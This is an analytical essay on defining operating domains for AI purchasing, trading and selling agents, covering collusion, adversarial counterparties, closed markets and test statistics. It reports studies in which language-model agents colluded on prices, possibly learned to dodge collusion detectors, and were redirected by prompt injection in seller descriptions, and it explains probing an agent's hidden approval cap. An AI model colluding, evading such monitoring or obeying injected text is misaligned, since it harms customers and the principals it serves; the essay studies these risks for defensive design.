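When the experimenters forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. This suggests the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, rather than merely failed to learn to compete. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take far too long in most real markets.

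Language models need much less time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two GPT-4 agents a similar pricing task for 300 rounds. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and these prices were higher when the prompt included a warning against undermining profit than when it included a statement that a lower price usually sells more.

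Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review this research and cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software arrived in 2017. They also describe simulated share traders that learn to collude by accident. After random losses, each algorithm treats aggressive trading as dangerous, so all of them trade cautiously and none corrects the error.

A collusive price is hard for an ODD to exclude because it can be a performatively stable point, where each agent sees data that support its current price. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, since nothing an agent hears there challenges its beliefs. If the manufacturer's selling agent had a condition limit on how much rivals' prices may move, stable collusive prices would not breach it, even while customers overpaid and the firm risked an antitrust investigation.

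### Replies to the argument

A size cap weakens the second premise for a single agent, because the market depends on its participants but hardly at all on one that trades 1% of the volume. The cap works only if it is small relative to the market. In a share that trades €4 million a day, the execution agent's limit of €2 million is half the volume, so the fund should also set the cap as a percentage of volume. A cap on order size doesn't address the combined effect of two sellers in the same market.

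The example of the hundred funds needs a stronger version of the third premise, in which agents that act alike count together as one large participant. One objection to this version is that funds may use different models, so their agents may not act alike. Hadfield and Koh note that mistakes by AI shoppers leave prices undistorted if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But independence is difficult to achieve. In the table of correlations, reducing ρ from 1 to 0.5 lowered the price move only from 2.0% to 1.7%. Mixing models made the bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets smaller for some models and larger for others. No fund controls which models the others use, and if one model is clearly the best, most funds will want it.

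A limit on aggregate share of trading treats similar agents as one participant and keeps that participant small, so it addresses the second premise for the group as a whole. A vendor with a hundred client funds could limit their combined net buying of any stock to 10% of that stock's daily volume. The price would then move by about 0.6% instead of 2%, but when every client wanted the same stock, each could buy only €200,000 of it. The vendor could apply the limit only to its own clients, whose orders it sees, while an exchange sees all orders but would need to know which model produced each one. A single fund can't impose such a limit and has to rely on signals like its cost ratio.

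The first premise also sets a condition that roads do not meet. Other drivers react to automated cars, for instance by pulling out in front of one that always gives way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a traffic forecast that defeats itself because drivers who hear that a route is quiet switch to it and fill it up. A fleet of robotaxis following the same forecast would also fill the route, yet regulators still approve ODDs for robotaxis. The difference is that a robotaxi company decides how many cars to put on the road and knows where each of them is, whereas a fund manager does not know how many other funds are running the same model or which shares it recommends to them.

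## The argument from adversarial counterparties

Reflexivity can occur without ill will, as when a hundred funds buy the same share and push up its price. Another argument against ODDs for economic agents is that some people profit when the agent makes a mistake. If the purchasing agent overpays by €500, a supplier gains €500, so suppliers have a reason to find out what makes it overpay. They may discover conditions that its designers never listed, and they can exploit even an agent that is far too small to move a market price.

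This makes ordinary test results misleading. Suppose the purchasing agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 situations inside its domain. If situations arise at random, the manufacturer can expect one such mistake in 1,000 orders. But a supplier who tries 3,000 different situations has a 95% chance of finding one that triggers a mistake, and can then repeat it with every order.

Let D be the set of situations inside the domain and L(s) the loss in situation s. A test on typical cases estimates the average of L(s). A determined counterparty pushes the loss towards

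max L(s), taken over all s in D

An agent's average loss across the domain D can be tiny even when its maximum loss is ruinous. Specifying an ODD means claiming that the agent works throughout D. That claim is about something close to the maximum loss, but most of the evidence for it is about the average.

### When better-informed traders accept the agent's price

The agent can lose money through adverse selection even if nobody targets it. Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract the people who gain most from it, often because they know something that the person making the offer doesn't. In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of how adverse selection affects dealers, who stand ready to buy and sell at posted prices.

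Suppose an asset is worth 110 or 90 with equal odds. A share α of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth 110 and sell if it is worth 90. The others know nothing and are equally likely to buy or sell. When somebody buys, the probability that the asset is worth 110 is therefore (1 + α)/2, and the dealer breaks even at a selling price of

110 × (1 + α)/2 + 90 × (1 − α)/2 = 100 + 10α

The fair selling price is 102 if 20% of traders are informed and 105 if 50% are. At a fair price, the dealer recovers from uninformed traders what it loses to informed ones.

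Suppose a firm tunes a dealing agent to the first market and moves it to the second, where it still sells at 102. The table shows what happens on average in 100 sales.

| Informed traders | Sales when the asset is worth 110 | Sales when the asset is worth 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60, each losing 8 | 40, each gaining 12 | 0 |
| 50% | 75, each losing 8 | 25, each gaining 12 | −300 |

The agent loses an average of 3 on each sale, although every trade is within its limits. The asset, the order sizes and the range of possible values are the same as before. Only the mix of traders has changed, and informed traders have no reason to identify themselves.

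The firm can still infer the change from the agent's results. In the first market, the result of a sale has a standard deviation of about 10, so an average loss of 3 is two standard errors from zero after about 43 sales of separate assets. By then the agent has lost about 130. A useful condition limit would therefore track how far prices move against the agent after it trades.

A price that is too generous can also attract informed traders. Suppose a new data service lets anyone learn the asset's value for a fee of 6 per trade. A trader who learns that the asset is worth 110 makes 8 by buying at 102, so the fee is worth paying. At a price of 105, the trader would make only 5, which would not cover the fee.

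### Two day traders in Norway

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how an automated system set its prices. The system belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reports that the police accused them of inflating the share prices of three companies on the Oslo Stock Exchange.

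According to the Supreme Court of Norway (2012), the men had noticed that the system's buying and selling prices changed in a pattern that did not depend on how many shares were traded. Under such a rule, a small purchase raises the price as much as a large one, so a trader can push the price up cheaply and then sell a larger holding. The men made series of trades and later reversed them, mostly at a profit. Information Age reported that Larsen told a newspaper he had not set out to trick the system, saying, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

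Both men received suspended prison sentences and fines in 2010, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. They won on appeal, and prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court, which acquitted them in May 2012 by three votes to two. The majority found that their conduct fit the statute's wording on market manipulation. It still acquitted them because the practice seemed to be generally accepted in the market, and because they had traded openly, given no false information and only reacted to an inefficiency. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* adds that two expert witnesses had described such trading as common practice.

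The majority was narrow, and a trader who lied would have had a weaker defence. But the case shows that exploiting a predictable agent can be lawful, so a principal can't count on a court to return the money. Timber Hill could have prevented the exploitation itself with a pricing rule that accounted for order size.

### Sellers and AI shoppers in Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and other AI agents sell for businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, used invented restaurants and building contractors, with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. A shopping agent could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive proposals and pay. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's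 gain from a purchase was

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a meal without the live music counted as a total loss.

Agents strongly favored the proposal that arrived first, choosing it 60–100% of the time and seldom choosing the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although by their own figures it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market (60% against 13.3%). The order of search results affected the leading models much less.

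Choosing the first proposal does harm only if some proposals are better than others. That harm appeared in a separate experiment, which increased the number of search results from three to 100. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early proposals.

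The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of it was familiar dishonest advertising, such as false awards, invented popularity or alarming claims about rivals. The rest was prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the AI agent reading it.

| Shopping agent's model | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none |
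| GPT-4.1 | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from the strongest prompt injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | The same, and false awards and popularity claims also worked |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. A firm that tested it only against deceptive text would have missed this weakness, which an honest competitor could exploit by making its offer first.

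This market was also easier than a real one, because neither side learned from earlier rounds. *Toolflation* (2026) let seller agents rewrite their product descriptions over repeated rounds to win over AI buyers. The sellers ran on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study describes the resulting market distortion as spontaneous.

### Newer evidence on AI buyers

Nobody appears to have repeated the proposal-order experiment on newer models, but related tests suggest that order still matters for some of them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, each in two orders. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves. The test varied the order on the page, not the order in which offers arrived. *A Cue's Hidden Price*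 (2026) also found that AI shoppers had a strong bias towards the first option, and *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a simulated market anchored the other side's opening offers.

Sellers can measure the preferences of agents that do compare options. In Kireyev's data, two small models were indifferent to price up to about $200 a night, so a hotel could raise its rate to $199 without losing their bookings. Given identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 and Phi-4 Mini at $393. If a customer set only a $400 maximum and a three-star minimum, an expensive booking could satisfy both, and the customer might never learn that another model would have paid less.

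Anthropic's *Project Deal* provides some evidence that people don't notice when a weaker agent gets them worse deals. Claude agents traded volunteers' unwanted belongings, with Claude Opus 4.5 representing some volunteers and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 representing others. Those with Opus got better deals, but those with Haiku did not notice their disadvantage. The experiment was a small pilot with self-selected participants.

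### Guarantees that hold against any opponent

Some limits work however clever or hostile the counterparty is. Examples are a fixed budget and a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If a bearing is worth €40 to a manufacturer and its software refuses any higher price, no negotiating trick can turn the purchase into a loss, provided that the bearing is genuine and the €40 valuation is correct. The manufacturer can still get a bad bargain, because the supplier may charge €39.99 for a bearing that others sell for €30.

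A market's rules can remove the need for the agent's domain to include a condition about how rivals bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) notes that bidding one's true value is then the best strategy regardless of what others do. If the manufacturer values a used lathe at €8,000, bidding more changes the result only when someone else has also bid more than €8,000, and the manufacturer would then overpay. Bidding less changes the result only when it makes the manufacturer lose a lathe it could have bought at a price it was happy with.

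In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid depends on what the others will bid, and a rival who can predict the agent's bid can beat it by a cent. The study still favours first-price auctions for many markets between agents, because they are simple and lost less value in its simulations than the worst-case theory predicts. This reasoning concerns the market as a whole, but a single principal may care more about protecting itself.

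An agent that insists on guarantees of this kind can lose its customers. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, the dealer can't lose on a sale at 110, but uninformed traders would hardly ever buy at that price. A price of 105 covers the dealer's expected losses as long as no more than 50% of traders are informed. If only 20% are informed, though, customers pay 3 more than they need to, and a competitor that charges 102 will take them. The principal has to choose how much hostility to insure against and rely on a budget for the rest.

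### How far roads differ

Roads have hostile people too. Drivers pull out in front of robotaxis, pranksters step into their path, and fraudsters stage crashes for insurance money. Robotaxis still have approved ODDs, so adversaries alone do not make a domain impossible to state.

People have more opportunity and incentive to exploit an AI agent than to interfere with a self-driving car. A prankster has to be on the street, risks injury and arrest, and usually gains only amusement. A dishonest seller can send a thousand messages from another country and keep the money from each success. If many firms use the same model, a trick that works on one agent may work on all of them. The law also protects the car more often, since deliberately causing a crash is a crime, while studying a dealer's prices may not be.

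The argument therefore defeats claims that rest only on average results. Project Vend's results with office staff, for example, were a poor guide to how such an agent would cope with reporters. The argument does not defeat a claim such as "the agent cannot lose more than €2,000 a day, whoever it deals with", because that claim assumes nothing about the other side's intentions.

Reid and colleagues advise firms whose agents meet strangers on open networks to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. An adversary can behave well for months to build trust, so a good record is weak evidence of good intent. They recommend limiting the stakes with each counterparty, setting conditions for withdrawing, and having testers play the counterparty and attack the agent. Identity checks and a short list of suppliers also help by reducing the number of attempts.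 For example, a bearings supplier that tries 3,000 odd offers will lose the manufacturer's business long before it finds one that works.

### What a published boundary gives away

Publishing an ODD tells adversaries where the edges are, but some parts are more useful to them than others.

| Published limit | What a counterparty could do with it |
|---|---|
| Reservation price of €40 for a bearing | Charge €40 |
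| Orders up to €20,000 need no approval | Keep a bad deal just below €20,000 |
| Trading stops when the price gap reaches 0.2% | Widen the gap in a thinly traded share to halt the agent halfway through an order |
| No derivatives | Very little |
| Payment only to listed accounts | Very little, unless it can change the list |

Limits that software enforces completely are the safest to publish. A thief who learns that the agent cannot pay an unlisted account may go elsewhere.

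Keeping a numerical threshold secret gives it limited protection, because a supplier can find it by testing. If the cap is between zero and €20,000, the supplier can offer goods at €10,000, see whether the agent accepts without referring the order to a person, and keep halving the remaining range. Eight offers locate the cap to within €100. Larsen needed only "a few" trades to see how Timber Hill's system behaved. A firm can slow this search by varying the threshold at random or by flagging suppliers whose offers look like probes.

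Secrecy also hinders outside review, because reviewers can't test a claim whose terms they don't know. A firm that keeps its agent's boundary private can redraw it after a failure and say the agent was outside its domain all along. Reid and colleagues point out that no participant in a shared market can accurately simulate the others' agents, so none can test the combined system alone. They propose shared test environments in which several firms enter their agents and see the results.

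A reasonable compromise is for the firm to publish the kinds of limit, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the conditions that the agent monitors, but to show the exact thresholds only to an auditor or regulator. The firm can also publish a hash of the full document on the day the agent starts work, so that after an incident a reviewer can recompute it and confirm that nobody has altered the document. The firm should add a long random string to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, a counterparty that knows everything except one threshold could try each plausible figure until the hash matches.

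## Closed and rule-bound markets as an alternative

A principal can't control how other traders behave, but a market's operator can decide who may join, what they may trade and how fast prices may move. If an agent handles strangers, unusual contracts and price jumps badly, its principal could let it trade only in a market whose rules limit all three. "Trade only on this market" is an action limit that software can enforce, and it could replace several condition limits for which software can only estimate whether the conditions hold.

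### Four degrees of closure

| Market | Who can take part | What the operator can fix | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated market | Agents that the experimenters create | Goods, rules and starting conditions | How the agents behave, and whether the results carry over to real trade |
| Members-only market | Firms or agents that the operator admits | Identities, permitted actions, deposits | Members' conduct and outside prices |
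| Public exchange | Anyone who trades through a broker | Contracts, price bands, trading halts | Prices, liquidity and traders' strategies |
| Open commerce | Anyone | Nothing, since only the law applies | Almost everything |

*BazaarBench* (2026) is a simulated second-hand marketplace in which 100 agents spend 30 days trading goods from a public sample of eBay listings. Researchers can copy the market as it stood on day 30, give 20 of the agents a different model and run another week from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a real market. The agents have only 31 types of action, but ten of these accept free text, which the platform stores without interpreting. The rules therefore restrict what agents do more than what they promise one another.

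The operator of a members-only market needs a test for admission. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to certified robustness instead of skill or past ratings, because an agent with good ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. Auditors would test the agent with attacks before admitting it, for example by checking whether it accepts fabricated claims.

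### Design, accident and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. People can build an agent economy intentionally, for a purpose such as safe experiments, or it can arise spontaneously as many firms adopt agents. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A simulation is intentional and almost impermeable. In a spontaneous, fully permeable economy, agents take part in ordinary commerce, and Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people act to prevent it.

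Origin matters because a market that arose by accident has no operator to write its rules or answer for them. In a permeable market, guarantees also depend on conditions outside it. Suppose a members-only steel market promises that prices will not move by more than 5% in a day. If the outside price then jumps by 12%, from €100 to €112, no member will sell inside the market at its €105 limit. The promise still holds, but nobody can buy steel there. The pump manufacturer has to buy outside to keep its factory running, so its agent faces the conditions the manufacturer joined the market to avoid.

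An operator can limit flows of money more easily than it can limit the influence of outside prices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate currencies for agents, with controls on exchanging them for ordinary money. If the manufacturer converted €50,000 into such a currency, its agent could lose at most that amount, as long as contracts made inside the market could not create debts outside it.

They acknowledge that sealing the market completely would make it useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They add that no single actor controls permeability. The operator of the steel market could block transfers of money but couldn't stop members from using the market's prices in outside contracts.

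In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this conflict between safety and usefulness the leakage problem. They propose that people check agents' outputs before they affect real systems, but concede that there could be too many to check.

### Project Deal

Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded volunteers' belongings, was an intentional and partly permeable market. It ran for a week in December 2025 and was open only to 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system without asking anyone to approve a deal. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

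Closing the market removed many of the dangers of open commerce, since the traders were colleagues with small budgets. Agents could still show poor judgement, and one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The market was not especially competitive or adversarial, so it provides little evidence about what a dishonest member could do.

Closing the market also did not make the bargaining equal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the deals from only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

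| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of having Opus as the seller | $2.68 more for the same item |
| Effect of having Opus as the buyer | $2.45 less for the same item |
| Average price, Opus selling to Opus | $18.63 |
| Average price, Opus selling to Haiku | $24.18 |
| Average fairness rating of deals, from 1 to 7 (4 is balanced) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The median price was $12, so the stronger model was worth about a fifth of a typical item's price. One Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

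An operator could make every member use the same model, but the members would then share its mistakes, as the traders did in Ouyang and Sui's simulated bubbles.

### How exchanges limit conditions for everyone

Public exchanges already restrict conditions for all traders. Their standard contracts fix the goods, the quantity and the delivery date, so traders choose only a price and a number of contracts. An agent that could trade only these contracts could not have drafted the onion deal at Project Vend. But the pump manufacturer may need a grade of steel that no standard contract covers.

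Price bands limit how fast a price can move. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for American investors, a share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and wider for many other shares. If the price reaches the edge and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* dates the system's approval to 31 May 2012, two years after the flash crash.

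Because the band follows the price, it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that falls by 1.5% a minute stays about 4% below its five-minute average, which is inside a 5% band, but loses 14% in ten minutes. An agent's own domain therefore still needs a limit on the total fall.

Market-wide halts do respond to the total. They depend on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close.

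| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

These halts apply across the share and futures exchanges. Options exchanges usually stop too, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), and futures have their own price limits, which vary by contract. This coordination keeps selling from moving to another exchange, but it also prevents agents from hedging. If a halt began when the share-execution agent was halfway through a switch between two American shares, its hedging program could not buy index futures to cover the shares it had not yet bought.

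The president of the New York Stock Exchange, quoted in IFLR's *PRIMER*, said that a pause in trading gives investors time to absorb information. There have been few chances to test this. Before 2020, American exchanges had halted the whole market only once, in October 1997, according to the broker moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*. They halted it four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold. The first halt evidently did not end the selling, though nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it.

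Halts can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the scheme. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone who feared being locked in had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. A pause in one market may also leave others unprotected. In the flash crash, individual shares collapsed after a pause had steadied index futures.

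### Market design as a layer of alignment

Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that in markets it also depends on the "market core", the rules by which orders enter, match and take priority. If those rules reward bad behaviour, improving each agent may not be enough. They distinguish four kinds of property:

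| Kind of property | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Core mechanism | No buy order stays unmatched beside a cheaper sell order | The rules alone |
| Strategic | Traders do not profit by racing to react first | The rules and how agents exploit them |
| Market quality | Spreads stay narrow and prices stable | The rules and how participants behave |
| Empirical regularity | Extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies | Patterns in data, which no rule guarantees |

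An operator can hope to prove properties of only the core mechanism. Such a proof covers every possible sequence of orders, including those a hostile trader would choose, while a simulation covers only the sequences it runs.

Rules can still influence strategic behaviour. Most exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose a dealer offers shares at €100.00 and news raises their value to €100.10. The fastest trader can buy before the dealer withdraws the offer, gaining €0.10 a share. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. The dealer has until the end of the interval to withdraw. If it is too slow, traders who saw the news have to outbid one another. Being a millisecond faster is therefore worth much less. Inverso and colleagues accept that batches make price discovery less continuous. They argue for a research programme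 and report no experiment.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested market rules on agents. Two simulated firms repeatedly chose how much to make of two products, and prices fell as total output rose. In earlier work, language-model agents in this setting had colluded by each taking over one product. *Institutional AI* compared no rules, a written ban on collusion in each agent's prompt, and a public system of penalties. In the penalty system, software checked the market data for signs of collusion and gave a suspect firm a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Firms could return to good standing.

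A penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding in each round, p the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty and S the expected loss from it. If collusion earns an extra €1,000 and the system catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least €4,000.

Penalties reduced collusion but did not eliminate it. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of the 90 with penalties, and the average score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The written ban brought no reliable improvement. The software and the researchers' main measure relied on similar signs of collusion, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid those signs.

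Other rules, such as requirements to publish more information, can backfire. In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers that saw more of their competitors' prices undercut one another more aggressively, which made the market less stable.

Trading rules also don't control what principals ask of their agents. Hadfield and Koh warn that principals may compete to make their agents tougher bargainers until worthwhile deals fail. For example, if a sale would create €40 of value but the buyer's and seller's agents each insist on €25 of it, they can't reach a deal.

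### What closure costs

A closed market has fewer traders, so each order moves prices further. Under the square-root law of price impact, a €20,000 order in a share with a daily volume of €200 million and a volatility of 2% moves the price by about 0.02%. In a members-only market with a hundredth of that volume, the same order would move it by about 0.2%, if the law holds in a market that small. Closure can therefore strengthen the reflexivity argument, because an agent too small to matter on a public exchange may have a noticeable effect among a few dozen members. Traders who can also deal outside would reduce the effect by moving prices back towards those outside, but they would also transmit outside shocks to the closed market.

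Strict safety standards can put careful members at a disadvantage, because safety checks take time and computing power and agents that skip them can offer lower prices. In their second paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, and deposits that an agent forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds it malicious or negligent. They admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

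Whoever controls admission to a market gains power over trade in it. A new supplier left off one firm's allowlist loses one customer, but a supplier denied membership in a market can lose every customer there. An operator may also exclude agents simply because they compete with its own. *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats certification as a possible remedy, since a platform would no longer be allowed to turn away certified agents arbitrarily. Some of the operator's power would then pass to whoever issues the certificates.

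## What evidence can support a claim about the domain

Suppose the pump manufacturer's insurer asks for proof that the purchasing agent works reliably within its domain. The manufacturer has to support three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false. For example, software may block every forbidden order while the agent buys the wrong bearings at a permitted price.

| Claim | Evidence | A result that would refute it |
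|---|---|---|
| Software enforces the limits | Inspection of the running system and attempted violations | An order for €20,001 goes through |
| The system notices when it leaves the domain | Tests at and beyond the boundary | The agent keeps ordering after the steel index has moved by 12% |
| The agent behaves acceptably inside the domain | Repeated runs and live records | The agent places more bad orders than the manufacturer said it would tolerate |

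### Trying to break the limits

An inspector compares the written limits with the settings of the running system. Hsu and colleagues give an example of a mismatch, in which a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credential also lets it write. Even a correct setting can have no effect. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that nobody had connected to the software that sent orders.

Testers therefore also have to attempt violations. For the purchasing agent, they could send an order for €20,001, an order to an unlisted supplier, and an eighth order of €20,000 in one week, which would exceed the weekly budget of €150,000. They should use the agent's credentials but bypass the language model, because if the model declines to place an order, the software check is never tested. Ordinary code usually gives the same answer every time, so a few attempts on either side of each limit are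 enough, as long as testers try every way the agent can spend money.

Tests that include the model can provide evidence about the agent's behavior as well as the controls. Hsu and colleagues record how often an agent attempts prohibited actions and how often the controls block them. They also set "floors", which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. In their example of a programming agent, a single attempted catastrophic action fails the agent, even if the controls block it.

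### Testing the boundary

The fund manager could test whether the share-execution agent notices an exit by replaying a trading day and either widening the gap between buying and selling prices from 0.19% to 0.21% or freezing the price feed. Testers would record whether the software stopped the agent, how long it took, and how often it stopped the agent unnecessarily. They need the last figure because software that always stops the agent would never miss an exit.

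Hsu and colleagues distinguish between recognising an exit from the domain and following an escalation rule, so some tests should involve situations that no rule mentions. Their test plan also covers hidden instructions in outside documents and inconsistent data. Forbidden requests used in tests should resemble the agent's real work, because many models in OffTopicEval refused plainly irrelevant questions but answered disguised ones.

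The claim should also state how long it takes to detect that the agent has left its domain. Software can detect a stale price within a second, but the loss of a trading edge takes about a year to detect, even with a good detector. A limit also can't be tested if nobody has written it down, which was the problem in August 2007.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

The manufacturer has to define what counts as a failure before testing. It might count any order for the wrong part, any price more than 10% above the best available quote, and any delivery that arrives after the factory has run out of parts. A language model can respond differently to the same task, so testers have to repeat each task. Hsu and colleagues want separate results for success, consistency, robustness to small changes and compliance with rules, instead of one combined score. They don't say how many repetitions are enough.

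Statistics can answer part of that question. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
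| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent with a true failure rate above 0.1% would complete 3,000 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. One failure in 3,000 runs would raise the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is good enough depends on the job. If the purchasing agent places 20 orders a week, that rate means about one bad order a year. The execution agent sends about 170 orders a day, so the same rate would mean a bad order about every six trading days.

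The purchasing agent would need almost three years to place 3,000 live orders, and the manufacturer would probably change the model before then. The execution agent would need only about 18 trading days, but its runs would not be independent, because orders on the same day face the same market. A common rule of thumb treats n runs in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

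independent runs. With 100 runs on each of 30 days and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275, and the bound rises to 1.1%.

Live records reflect real suppliers and real prices, but they contain only the failures that somebody noticed. If the agent regularly overpays by 12%, the invoices will look normal. The manufacturer should have a buyer check a random sample of orders that seemed fine.

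### What five past crises show

Suppose the fund manager replays five past crises and the execution agent handles all of them well. This supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the agent fails in fewer than about 45% of crises. An agent that fails in 40% of crises would still handle five in a row about 8% of the time. Showing that the agent fails in fewer than 10% of crises would require 29 crises without a failure, which would take 145 years if one came every five years. Sending thousands of orders during one crisis doesn't help much, because the same shock affects them all.

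More data from calm periods doesn't help either. Let q be the share of orders that the agent sends during crises. Its overall failure rate is

p = (1 − q) × p_calm + q × p_crisis

If 0.2% of orders are placed in crises, an agent that never fails in calm markets but fails on 45% of its crisis orders has an overall failure rate of 0.09%. That is below the upper bound that 3,000 runs without a failure support. Another million calm orders without a failure would push the bound on the calm failure rate towards zero but leave the bound on the crisis failure rate at 45%. The average also doesn't show that the failures happen together, when losses are likely to be largest.

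A simulator can produce 3,000 crises in an afternoon, and if the agent handles them all, its failure rate in crises of that kind is probably below 0.1%. But if one real crisis in ten involves something the simulator leaves out, and the agent fails in all of those, its real failure rate would be about 10%. The simulator's designers have probably fitted it to the few past crises already on record, so it adds little independent evidence about the next one. A simple replay of historical prices is also flawed because it lets the agent sell any amount without pushing the price down.

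Hsu and colleagues ask testers to state how the test setting differed from the real deployment, including any differences in data, permissions, response times and failure conditions. Simulated failures are often more useful than simulated successes, because engineers can trace a failure to its cause and check whether that cause exists in the real market.

The fund manager needs less evidence if the domain excludes crises, but then has to show that the software detects extreme volatility and that the fallback works. Testers can check the detector with artificial prices, since it responds only to the numbers it receives. The fallback is harder to test because it may have to trade during the crisis.

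### Levels of assurance

The MLCommons draft grades evidence by whether anyone has tested the deployment and who tested it. A bank's claim about an agent has the same form at every level of evidence.

| Level | What happens | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The bank compiles its documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result | This is what we believe we have deployed |
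| 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions we tested |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in that environment | The same, but an outsider did the testing |

A separate label marks agents that an independent assessor has tested on hidden scenarios in a shared environment. Banks could use the results to compare agents, but the results provide no additional assurance about how an agent behaves in a particular bank.

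Level 3 makes it harder for a bank to hide or overlook a bad result, but it doesn't increase the number of crises available as evidence. Five crises without a bad result therefore support a bound of 45% at every level.

The bank can reach different levels for the autonomy tier (T), the operational design domain (O), the permitted and prohibited actions (A) and the controls (C). The weakest sets the headline level:

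L_headline = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

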